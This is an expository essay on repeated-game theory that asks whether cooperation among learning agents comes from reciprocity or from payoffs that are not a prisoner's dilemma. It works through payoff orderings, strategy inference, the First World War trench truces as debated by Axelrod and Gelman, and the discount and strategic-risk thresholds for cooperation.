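# Testing whether cooperation among learning agents comes from reciprocity or from payoffs that are not a prisoner's dilemma

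## Two explanations for the same cooperation

Animals, people and computer programs that meet the same partner many times often come to cooperate, even where each could apparently gain in the short run by exploiting the other. Biologists, economists and computer scientists usually explain this by reciprocity, in which each agent makes its cooperation depend on how its partner has behaved, so an agent that stops cooperating soon loses its partner's cooperation. A rival explanation is that private and joint interest may never have conflicted, because cooperating already gave a higher payoff, or was safer, within each encounter. Cooperation that rests on reciprocity should decay once the partner no longer retaliates or the meetings are about to end, while cooperation that rests on the payoffs of each encounter should survive both changes.

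Suppose two agents meet a hundred times and cooperate every time. They may both be playing tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, or they may both be cooperating regardless of what the partner does. The hundred rounds look the same either way. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a study of people in repeated games, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber point out that a pair who cooperate in every round leave no data on how either would have answered a defection. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) makes the general point that any two players with "nice" strategies, meaning strategies that never defect first, cooperate fully with each other, whatever else their strategies contain.

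### The single round

Game theorists call the single round that agents repeat the stage game. In the simplest version, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Four letters stand for what one player can receive:

- T (temptation), for defecting on a cooperator
- R (reward), for mutual cooperation
- P (punishment), for mutual defection
- S (sucker's payoff), for cooperating with a defector

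A player who expects the partner to cooperate chooses between R and T, and one who expects the partner to defect chooses between S and P. Either payoff in each pair can be larger, which gives four orderings. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) names the two motives for defecting as greed (T exceeds R) and fear (P exceeds S). The first three matrices below come from that paper, and the fourth rearranges the same numbers. Each shows the payoffs to the player who picks the row.

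| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 4 | P = 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma T > R > P > S, so greed and fear are both reasons to defect. Defecting earns one point more here whatever the partner does, so a self-interested player defects in a single round. Two such players get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Repeated versions usually add the condition 2R > T + S. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a preference for mutual cooperation over an equal chance of being the lone cooperator or the lone defector. Without this condition, two players could do as well or better by taking turns exploiting each other.

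| Stag hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 3 | P = 1 |

In a stag hunt, R > T and P > S, so a player does best by matching the partner's choice. Suppose R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the partner cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then earns 4p on average, and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Cooperating is better when p is above one half. A player who believes p is lower than that will defect out of caution rather than to exploit the partner.

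| Snowdrift game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 1 |
| Defect | T = 4 | P = 0 |

In a snowdrift game, also known as chicken, T > R and S > P, so each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. With these numbers, a self-interested player cooperates if p is below one half and defects if it is above.

| Harmony game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
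|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 4 | S = 1 |
| Defect | T = 3 | P = 0 |

In a harmony game, R > T and S > P, so cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. A self-interested player therefore cooperates even in a single round with a stranger.

The name a study gives its game may not match the payoff ordering its agents faced. Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state the strict inequalities of the prisoner's dilemma but train their agents on a "weak" version, with R = 1, T between 1 and 2, and both P and S equal to 0. Because P equals S, an agent loses nothing by cooperating with a defector. This removes fear as a reason to defect and puts the game on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. At T = 1, an agent also gains nothing by defecting against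 a cooperator, which removes greed as a reason too.

Counting losses that the matrix omits can also change the order of the payoffs. If a player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma above also loses 2 points in the same round, as a soldier in a trench may expose himself by firing, T falls to 2 and P to −1, while R and S stay at 3 and 0. The players are now in a harmony game, and the threat of retaliation isn't needed to explain their cooperation.

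### Strategies for repeated play

When the round repeats, a player can make each choice depend on earlier ones. A strategy is a complete rule for what the player does after every possible history. A player who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later, and in a prisoner's dilemma that loss can outweigh the immediate gain if future rounds count heavily enough.

Besides tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov strategies come up often. A grim trigger player cooperates until a defection occurs and defects from then on. A Pavlov player, also known as a win-stay, lose-shift player, repeats its previous choice after receiving T or R and switches after receiving P or S.

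A few numbers are enough to describe each of these. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* uses five: the player's chance of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* labels those outcomes by the payoff the player just received, as the table below does.

| Strategy | First round | After R | After S | After T | After P |
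|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0 after T in the grim row follows the definition in Fudenberg and colleagues, in which a defection by either player triggers the punishment. In other definitions, only the partner's defections trigger it.

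Two players who always cooperate with each other only ever receive R, so their record gives an observer evidence about the first two columns of the table but none about the other three. The top four strategies are identical in those two columns, so all ten possible pairs of them, counting each strategy paired with itself, leave the same record.

The two explanations are easier to tell apart when cooperation is only nearly perfect. In the next table, both players use the same strategy, and one of them, A, defects by accident in round 3. Each cell gives A's move first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

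| Both players use | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | DC | CC | CC | CC |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Grim trigger | DC | DD | DD | DD |
| Pavlov | DC | DD | CC | CC |

One accidental defection gives an observer more evidence about why players cooperate than any number of further cooperative rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues used errors partly for this purpose. In their main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, which led players into histories they would seldom have reached otherwise. But a player who retaliates only after two defections in a row looks like an unconditional cooperator after a single error. Errors also change the behaviour that the experimenter wants to observe. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 65% of players in games with errors used strategies that depend on more than the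 previous round, compared with 28% in games without errors.

*Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021) starts from the premise that players who learn from one another see only moves, and often cannot recognise a strategy from them. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013) tested how 46 participants infer strategies from moves. Each participant saw records of ten rounds and drew the strategy they thought most likely to have produced one player's moves. In one record, the opponent cooperated three times and then defected to the end, while the player cooperated four times and then defected to the end. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and a counting plan (cooperate four times, then defect whatever the opponent does) all fit this record perfectly. Twenty-one participants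 drew grim trigger, eleven drew tit-for-tat and one drew a counting plan.

People thus seem inclined to see retaliation even when a fixed schedule would explain the moves equally well. The design exaggerates this tendency somewhat, because participants earned a bonus if their drawing matched somebody else's, which rewarded the obvious answer, and because the counting plan took five states to draw while grim trigger took two. The same participants did well when the record contained the evidence they needed. When shown a player who kept cooperating through four defections, 40 of the 46 drew "always cooperate".

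Strategies can sometimes be inferred from choices alone. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) elicited people's strategies directly, then tested whether statistical methods could recover them from round-by-round choices. The methods did fairly well. But always defecting was among the three most common strategies in that experiment, alongside tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so the data contained plenty of defections to respond to. When a pair has cooperated from the start, there are no defections in the data, and statistical methods can't show how either agent would respond to one.

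### What counts as a learning agent

A learning agent can be an animal, a person, a reinforcement learner or a trained language model. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward over the long run, without being shown the right action.

This method does not require a program to understand that it has a partner. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained each treated the other as part of the environment. Such an agent can still learn to reciprocate if it observes enough of what its partner does and the reward favours a response. The Pavlov rule can produce reciprocal behaviour using only the player's own last move and payoff. A Pavlov player who has just cooperated will cooperate again if its partner cooperated and defect if its partner defected.

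A language model does most of its learning before the game begins. During play, it typically reads the earlier rounds as text and chooses its next move while its parameters stay fixed. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the terms researchers use for people, and distinguishes memoryless strategies, such as always cooperate, from retaliatory ones, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Reciprocity in this sense is a pattern of behaviour, so the same kind of test can be used on a fish, a student and a program.

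### Two questions to keep apart

An observer who sees steady cooperation needs to find out whether the stage game is a prisoner's dilemma and whether each agent's behaviour depends on what its partner has done. The observer can check the first by examining the payoffs and the second by examining how each agent responds to its partner. Contingency is a measurable change in an agent's behaviour caused by a change in its partner's earlier behaviour.

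The stage game can be a prisoner's dilemma without any contingency, as when two unconditional cooperators play it. Contingency can also appear where there is no prisoner's dilemma, and this case is easier to misread. In the stag hunt above, a player who has just seen the partner defect may expect the partner to defect again. Cooperating would then earn 0 and defecting would earn 1, so the player switches to defection. The player need not intend to punish or deter anyone, because defecting is the better reply to a defector in that round, but an onlooker would call the switch retaliation. In a harmony game the same switch would lower the player's payoff by one point, so it would need some other explanation.

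Each combination of answers supports a different conclusion, and the experimenter has to ask the second question about both agents. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, agent A always cooperates and agent B plays tit-for-tat. A's actions don't depend on B's. But A gets 3 in every round, and if it switched to constant defection it would get 4 once and 1 in every round after that. Cooperating is better for A because B would retaliate against defection. Reciprocity may well explain how A learned to cooperate, and an experimenter who tested only A would miss it.

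### Concern for the partner, and incomplete learning

Some agents may cooperate because the partner's payoff matters to them. Wang and colleagues build this into reinforcement learners by adding the partner's reward, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, to the agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a weight of one half changes R to 4.5, S to 2, T to 4 and P to 1.5. R now exceeds T and S exceeds P, so the agent is in effect playing a harmony game, even though its stated payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, any weight above one third has this effect.

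This explanation therefore bears on the first question as much as on the agent's motives, because the payoffs an experimenter writes down may differ from the ones the agent's behaviour serves. Fudenberg and colleagues looked for an effect of concern for others by having their participants also play a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another who has no say. They concluded that such concern did not seem to be a key factor in who cooperated where selfish payoffs strongly supported cooperation. Their conclusion leaves open how much concern for others matters where selfish payoffs favour defection.

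The other possible explanation is incomplete learning. Fudenberg and colleagues ran one treatment in which the benefit of cooperation was so small that always defecting was the only equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that no player could gain by abandoning alone when everyone used it. Always defecting also earned the most in that treatment, but participants still cooperated 32% of the time. In the treatments that favoured cooperation, a substantial number kept defecting even though it earned them little. Fudenberg and colleagues interpret both results as signs that people were still learning how best to respond to others. Reinforcement learners have a cruder version of the same problem because they explore by making some choices at random. Leibo and colleagues had their agents choose entirely at random at the start of training, then reduced the share of random choices to one in ten. Cooperation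 early in such a run may be due to chance, so testing whether it lasts requires further training under unchanged payoffs.

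## A historical case: truces in the trenches of the First World War

The best-known field example of cooperation between repeated opponents is from the Western Front of the First World War. Between the big battles, British, French and German troops often avoided harming the men opposite them. Some sectors stayed quiet altogether. In others, the two sides spared each other at mealtimes, respected safe areas, or followed local rules about which attacks warranted retaliation. Senior officers in all three armies tried to stop this "live and let live" system.

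In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) explained the truces as reciprocity in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He took his facts from a 1980 history by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had used diaries, letters and reminiscences from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Axelrod acknowledges that he added the prisoner's dilemma himself.

### Axelrod's reasons for the payoffs

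In Axelrod's analysis, the players are the small units that faced each other across 100 to 400 yards of no-man's-land, typically battalions of about a thousand men. A battalion was large enough for the enemy to hold it responsible for fire from its sector, and small enough to control its own men. At any time it could shoot to kill or deliberately shoot to miss. Axelrod argues that the payoffs from these choices were ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma.

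| Inequality | Meaning in the trenches | Axelrod's reason |
|---|---|---|
| T > R | If the enemy holds back, shooting to kill is better than holding back | Weakening the enemy helps the unit survive if a major battle comes to the sector |
| P > S | If the enemy shoots to kill, doing the same is better than holding back | The same |
| R > P | Mutual restraint is better than mutual killing | Both units would suffer for little or no relative gain |
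| 2R > T + S | Mutual restraint is better than random turns at attacking | He states this preference without arguing for it |

The temptation to shoot therefore depends entirely on the value of weakening the enemy. Axelrod calls this a short-run advantage, but a battalion would benefit from it only if a battle later took place there.

Some details in Axelrod's own chapter suggest that the benefit of weakening the enemy was often small. He quotes a soldier who thought some sectors were quiet because neither side meant to advance there. If so, neither side had a battle to prepare for in those sectors. Battalions changed places with the ones behind them about every eight days, so the unit that did the damage might not be the unit that later fought. Axelrod also mentions that replacements kept units going despite their casualties. If the enemy replaced its losses too, killing a few men weakened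 the unit opposite only for a while.

Axelrod's case for reciprocity depends on the same units having faced each other for long periods. He points out that the first months of the war, when the armies were still moving, were very bloody, and that restraint appeared in many places once the lines had settled. This timing fits his explanation, but soldiers now also had trenches to hide in, which made keeping their heads down much safer than it had been in the open.

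### The objection that shooting did not pay

Joanne Gowa, also a political scientist, challenged these payoffs in a review of the book, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986). In a note she quotes Ashworth's remark that aggression and survival were "inversely related", meaning that the more bombs, bullets and shells passed between the trenches, the more likely each man was to be killed or injured. The remark concerns fire in both directions, so it mainly supports R > P, which Axelrod accepts. Whether T exceeds R depends on what happened to a unit that shot while the other side held back.

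The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in *Methodology as ideology* (2008) that soldiers on the Western Front were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma, repeated or otherwise, because holding fire immediately reduced their risks. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front*, he reasons that a soldier who fires makes himself a possible target, since the enemy may well shoot back at the place the shot came from. This danger is an exposure cost, meaning a loss that the hostile act itself brings in the same round, apart from any later retaliation.

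If the risk of exposure outweighed the gain from shooting, the fighting is harder to explain than the truces. Gelman argues that commanders forced soldiers to fight. *When do stories work?* (Gelman and Basbøll, 2014) describes a stable outcome in which both sides duck down in their trenches and don't shoot until their commanders intervene. Axelrod's chapter has plenty of evidence of such pressure. The British army court-martialled several soldiers for arranging truces and punished whole battalions. Headquarters also demanded proof of patrols, so one unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever asked. But soldiers protecting a truce in a repeated prisoner's dilemma would also have avoided patrols, so these evasions don't show which game they were in.

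Gelman and Basbøll also mention a well-known estimate that only a quarter of American soldiers in a position to fire in the Second World War did so. They warn that S. L. A. Marshall, who made the estimate, may have fabricated it, so it is weak evidence.

Gelman's descriptions leave some doubt about which game he has in mind. Mutual ducking is stable only if R exceeds T, which is true of both a stag hunt and a harmony game. His lecture slides, *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science* (2005), also state that shooting is risky whether or not the other side shoots. If that risk always outweighs the gain, the soldiers are in a harmony game. The difference affects how to interpret retaliation, because returning fire benefits a soldier in a stag hunt but not in a harmony game.

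A reader of Gelman's blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years in my criticism* replied that Gelman had overlooked repetition. The reader argued that in a single encounter, soldiers would do better to shoot the enemy and go home to fame and money, and that restraint was worthwhile only because they expected to face the same men for months. Gelman answered that even in a single encounter, soldiers would have no individual incentive to risk their lives by shooting.

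Gelman is right that Axelrod's explanation fails, even with repetition, unless there was something to gain by shooting. The gain the reader suggests, fame and money, differs from Axelrod's because it comes from the soldier's own side, and an army could offer or withhold it. But Gelman's answer is also a claim about payoffs, which neither he nor Axelrod measured.

In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod responds to several criticisms of his work, including the effect of misunderstandings on tit-for-tat and the many possible outcomes of repeated games. He doesn't discuss the trench payoffs there, but he writes that he meant the case as an illustration and didn't expect it to convince people, because he had picked it from a huge number of possible historical events.

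### How the choice of player and round changes the game

Axelrod and Gelman are partly describing different games, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose that a battalion that shoots to kill gains 3 points by weakening the enemy and pays an exposure cost of 1, and that its fire costs the enemy battalion 5. If both hold fire, each gets 0. The payoffs are then:

- T = 3 − 1 = 2
- R = 0
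- P = 3 − 1 − 5 = −3
- S = −5

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the exposure cost is 4 instead of 1, T falls to −1 and P to −6, and the battalion is in a harmony game. When payoffs add up in this way, shooting gives a higher payoff within the round only if the gain is larger than the exposure cost.

Retaliation lowers the battalion's payoff in later rounds. Suppose the exposure cost is 1, the enemy answers one round of killing fire with one of its own, and the battalion weights the next round at 0.8 times the present one. The reply then takes 5 × 0.8 = 4 points from the battalion, more than the 2 it gained by shooting, so the battalion holds its fire because it expects retaliation. A reply three times as heavy would take 12 points. With an exposure cost of 4, shooting already loses a point before the enemy replies, so the battalion would hold its fire even if it expected no retaliation.

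The answer also depends on whose payoffs go into the matrix. Axelrod reasons about battalions and Gelman mostly about individual soldiers. If the battalion's gains and losses are spread evenly over its thousand men, the share of a man who fires is 0.003 of a point from the 3-point gain and 0.005 of a point from the damage done by enemy fire, but he alone bears the whole exposure penalty.

The high command's payoffs are different again. According to Axelrod, the Allies followed a strategy of attrition. On his account, they counted equal losses on both sides as a net gain because Germany would run out of men first. Damage to the enemy is therefore worth 7 in the last row of the table.

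| Player | Gain from shooting | Exposure cost | Loss from enemy fire | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion, low exposure | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Battalion, high exposure | 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −5 | Harmony game |
| Soldier who fires | 0.003 | 1 | 0.005 | −0.997 | 0 | −1.002 | −0.005 | Harmony game |
| Allied high command | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | −5 | Deadlock |

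When comparing arms races with the truces, Gowa mentions Deadlock, a game in which both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Axelrod reports that the British, French and German commands all wanted to end the truces. This fits Deadlock better than it fits Axelrod's description of the war at the national level as roughly zero-sum, meaning that one side's losses were the other's gains. In a strictly zero-sum war, if attrition favoured the Allies, the German command should have welcomed the truces.

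The first and third rows describe the same shot. It benefits the battalion but harms the man who fires it, so Axelrod could be right about battalions and Gelman about soldiers. The battalion would then have to make its men shoot, much as Gelman describes commanders doing. Axelrod treats the battalion as a single player because it had formal and informal means of controlling its men, so his matrix applies only to the extent that those means worked.

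Axelrod also compares shooting to kill with shooting to miss, whereas Gelman compares shooting with staying down. If soldiers have to fire anyway because their officers expect to hear it, they face the same danger from exposure whichever way they aim. In the example, the soldier's R becomes −1, while his T stays at −0.997. With P at −1.002 and S at −1.005, the order is now T > R > P > S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. But he gains only 0.003 by aiming to hit, so even a slight chance of drawing an aimed reply would outweigh that gain.

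The length of a round is harder to settle. Gelman's exposure cost includes the enemy shooting back at the place the shot came from, and Axelrod could call the same reply retaliation. For the low-exposure battalion, if a round lasts a minute, the reply comes in a later round and T is 2. If a round lasts a day, the reply comes in the same round, and cooperating means not shooting first. Suppose that on any day when somebody shoots, each side fires on the other once. Each side then gets 3 − 1 − 5 = −3, whoever shot first. T, P and S are all −3 while R is still 0, so neither side gains by shooting first, and the game lies on the border between a stag hunt and a harmony game. The soldiers' behaviour is the same in both versions.

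We can separate exposure from retaliation by asking whether the enemy would have shot back even if the two sides were never going to meet again. The danger from a sentry who fires at any target he can see counts as exposure, because he would shoot anyway, while a unit that fires back only to discourage future attacks is retaliating. This test doesn't depend on how long a round lasts, but it requires knowing why the enemy fired, which soldiers' letters and diaries only sometimes reveal.

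### What the soldiers' behaviour shows

Axelrod's most direct evidence for reciprocity is retaliation. Units often answered an unacceptable attack with two or three times as much fire. One British soldier wrote that his side seldom used rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one. This is good evidence that each side's conduct depended on the other's, since the Germans retaliated against British fire and the British held back because they expected retaliation.

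The German retaliation does not establish that T, the payoff from firing on a side that holds its fire, was larger than R, the payoff from mutual restraint, because returning fire would also be the better response in a stag hunt. Replying threefold looks more like deterrence than self-defence, which suggests that the Germans thought the British might otherwise fire more. But the British might have fired more because their officers demanded it, even if the men themselves had nothing to gain.

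Restraint is stronger evidence of reciprocity when an attack would not have exposed the attackers. In 1915 a soldier wrote that it would be "child's play" to shell the road behind the German trenches while it was full of ration wagons and water carts, but that the Germans would respond by cutting off British rations. Artillery could shell the road from a distance, so the danger of showing oneself can't explain the restraint.

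*Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) describes a related tactic from Ashworth's history. Enemy gunners were hard to reach, so infantrymen persuaded their own gunners to answer enemy shelling by shelling the enemy's infantry, who then pressed their gunners to stop. The threat worked even though the gunners were in little danger, so reciprocity seems the better explanation for restraint by artillery. Gelman's explanation, that attacking exposes soldiers to danger, is most convincing for riflemen and patrols.

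Axelrod also describes harmless displays of skill. German snipers fired at spots on cottage walls until they had cut a hole, and artillery crews placed a few accurate shots to show what damage they could do. He interprets these displays as showing that a unit could retaliate if it had to. Threatening an enemy who had no reason to attack would serve little purpose, so the displays suggest that each side thought the other might have a reason to attack. As with the grenades, that reason could have come from the enemy's commanders.

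The displays are also evidence about how much firing exposed a soldier to danger. A sniper who keeps firing at a wall reveals his position for no military gain. If firing had been very dangerous in itself, snipers would hardly have done it for show. Routine artillery fire suggests the same. One British gun fired at the same target every evening at seven, and some German soldiers crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. During a truce, the danger of firing apparently depended on whether the enemy took the shot as hostile. This favours Axelrod, although these cases come from sectors where the two sides already trusted each other.

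The way truces began is evidence against a harmony game, in which holding fire would have been best whatever the enemy did. Some truces began because both sides fetched their food at the same hour. Others began when heavy rain made a serious attack almost impossible, and the quiet sometimes lasted after the weather improved. In a harmony game, soldiers would not have needed shared mealtimes or bad weather to stop firing. Their behavior makes more sense if each side's best choice depended on what it expected from the other, as in a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

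Axelrod attributes the collapse of the truces to raids. The high command ordered parties of ten to two hundred men to enter the enemy's trenches and kill or capture whoever they found. Prisoners or casualties proved that a raid had taken place, so soldiers could no longer pretend to fight. In a short story that Ashworth retells, British soldiers ordered to raid obtain a newly dead body from the Germans instead, and the high command is satisfied. Axelrod argues that real units could not avoid raids this way. Once headquarters controlled the timing and scale of attacks, units could not let a cycle of revenge die down.

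Gelman's explanation leads to the same expectation, since commanders who could check on attacks could make restraint worse for soldiers than fighting. A stag hunt does too, because a unit that no longer trusts its enemy does better to attack. Ashworth himself wrote that raiding replaced an expectation of trust with mistrust. Sectors where only one side had orders to raid would be more informative. If the other side kept holding its fire, that would suggest a harmony game, but if it struck back, the game could still be a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

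The payoffs may also have changed during the truces. Axelrod describes a sudden salvo that landed while British and Saxon troops were standing on their parapets. A Saxon soldier climbed back up to apologise and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod takes the apology as genuine regret, and suggests that long cooperation made the two sides care about each other and value mutual restraint more. Such concern can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game, as the example in the first section showed. A truce that began because each side feared retaliation might later have continued without that fear.

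### Where there were no truces

Northcott and Alexandrova argue that the repeated prisoner's dilemma does not explain the truces at all. A tit-for-tat player answers each attack with one attack, and two such players would never breach a truce, but in the trenches retaliation was often threefold and breaches were common. Soldiers also had to find ways to restore calm after a breach, and they relied on rituals and a sense of moral obligation that the model leaves out.

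These discrepancies count against tit-for-tat more than against reciprocity in general. Stray shells and individual hotheads could breach a truce that both units wanted, and a unit can respond to the enemy's behaviour without matching it shot for shot. Northcott and Alexandrova accept that soldiers understood reciprocity, and report that both Ashworth and the soldiers found its logic so obvious that they mentioned it only briefly or took it for granted. Their criticism of Axelrod's payoffs is more damaging. They call his argument for the inequalities "rather brief and informal", and point out that he fitted the model after the event, when other games might have fitted just as well.

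They also ask why most of the front had no truce. They report, from Ashworth's figures, that truces existed about a quarter of the time. Axelrod, in the notes to his book, cites the same pages for a higher figure, about a third of the periods that British divisions spent in the trenches. By either figure, fighting was more common than restraint, even before the army stepped up its raids.

Repeated contact can't easily explain this difference, because units without truces also spent long periods in fixed trenches. Ashworth's explanation relies largely on the different attitudes and incentives of elite and other units. Truces occurred overwhelmingly between non-elite units. This suggests that payoffs mattered, since units in similar trenches behaved differently when their incentives differed. The pattern is also a problem for the simplest version of Gelman's objection. If holding fire was the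 safest choice for every soldier, quiet should have been normal, and explaining why it wasn't requires bringing in commanders and elite units.

Better records might narrow the disagreement, but T would still be the hardest payoff to estimate. A historian would need to know how units fared when they attacked during a truce and the enemy did not retaliate. Where the enemy usually retaliated, there would be few such cases.

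## What theory predicts from payoffs and risks

Axelrod and Gelman disagreed about payoffs that neither could measure. An experimenter who knows the payoffs of the stage game can easily calculate how heavily the future must count before the threat of retaliation can keep two self-interested players cooperating. The same calculation identifies the games in which they need no threat to cooperate.

### How much the future has to count

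The continuation weight, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the next round counts relative to the present one. A player multiplies a payoff one round ahead by δ, a payoff two rounds ahead by δ², and so on. In laboratory games, δ is usually the chance that another round follows, so the average game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or ten rounds at δ = 0.9.

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once. The partner then defects for good, and the player does best to defect as well, because P is larger than S. Defecting is therefore worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

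R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs that researchers use most often, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.5, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) rescales the payoffs so that T is 1 and P is 0, which reduces the condition to R ≥ 1 − δ. Neither form of the condition includes S.

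Tit-for-tat punishes less than grim trigger, so a player has more ways to exploit it. Defecting for good earns the same against both, which gives the same condition. But a player facing tit-for-tat can also defect once and then go back to cooperating. It gets T in the first round and S in the second, while the partner retaliates, and after that the two cooperate again. Compared with steady cooperation, the player gains T − R now and loses R − S a round later. The defection doesn't pay if δ(R − S) is at least T − R, or

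δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With these payoffs, δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3 to deter a player from defecting once against tit-for-tat and then returning to cooperation. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating repeats the same gain and loss every two rounds, so alternation adds no further condition. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if δ meets both this condition and the one for grim trigger, so here it needs a higher δ than grim trigger does. The ratio (T − R)/(R − S) is below 1 only if 2R > T + S, which is one reason repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma add that requirement.

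With the invented trench payoffs, both ratios are 0.4 for the battalion with a low exposure cost (T = 2, R = 0, P = −3, S = −5), so it would hold its fire for fear of retaliation whenever the next round counted at least 0.4 times as much as the present one. For the Allied high command (T = 6, R = 0, P = 1), the grim-trigger ratio is 1.2. Since δ can't exceed 1, no threat of this kind could have made the high command want a truce.

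In the harmony game from the first section (R = 4, T = 3, S = 1, P = 0), the grim-trigger ratio is −1/3. Any δ satisfies the condition, including zero, so the players cooperate even if they will never meet again. The grim threat would hardly be believable in that game, because a partner who carried it out would get 0 in each round of mutual defection and could get 1 by cooperating. The ratio is also negative in a stag hunt, because R exceeds T, so two players who each expect the other to cooperate don't need future rounds to make cooperation worthwhile.

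Tit-for-tat can deter defection even when retaliating would lower the retaliator's own payoff. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. If the other retaliates, they fall into alternating defections, and the retaliator gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26 at δ = 0.9. If it forgives the defection, they return to mutual cooperation, worth 30. Forgiving gives a higher payoff whenever δ is above 2/3. A program that learns only against a tit-for-tat partner may therefore learn to cooperate without learning to retaliate, like agent A in the first section. Grim trigger doesn't have this problem, because a player whose partner will defect forever gets less by cooperating than by defecting.

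### Strategic risk

A δ above these thresholds makes cooperation possible but not necessarily likely. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any δ, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Each player therefore has to guess which plan the other will follow. Strategic risk is what a player could lose by cooperating when it is unsure whether its partner will cooperate.

To account for this risk, Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels, in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, start from axioms about how players select an equilibrium and derive a critical δ strictly higher than the standard one. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, arrive at the same value by comparing a cooperative equilibrium with the one in which both players always defect, which they treat as the only safe equilibrium.

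The value is easiest to derive if each player has only two plans, grim trigger and always defect. Each cell below gives the total payoff to the player who picks the row.

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| Always defect | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

Tit-for-tat would produce the same four entries, so the argument covers it as well.

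If the partner plays grim trigger, a player gains (R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P) by doing the same instead of always defecting. This is the upper entry in the first column minus the lower one. If the partner always defects, a player who tries grim trigger loses P − S, but only once, because both players defect from the second round on.

Now let p be the player's belief, as a probability, that the partner plays grim trigger. The two plans pay the same when p times the gain equals (1 − p) times the loss. Solving for p gives the break-even belief:

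p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P)].

A player should try grim trigger if they think the probability of cooperation is above p*, and defect if they think it is below. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, call p* the size of the "basin of attraction" of always defecting, because it is the size of the range of beliefs for which defecting has the higher expected payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the loss is always 1 and the gain depends on δ.

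| δ | Gain if the partner plays grim trigger | Loss if the partner always defects | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 |

At δ = 0.5, where grim trigger only just sustains cooperation, a player would have to be certain of its partner. At δ = 0.6 it can give even odds. Game theorists say that grim trigger "risk-dominates" always defecting when it is the better bet at even odds, which here means when the gain exceeds the loss. Setting the two equal gives Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo's threshold:

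δ = (T + P − R − S)/(T − S) = (5 + 1 − 3 − 0)/5 = 0.6.

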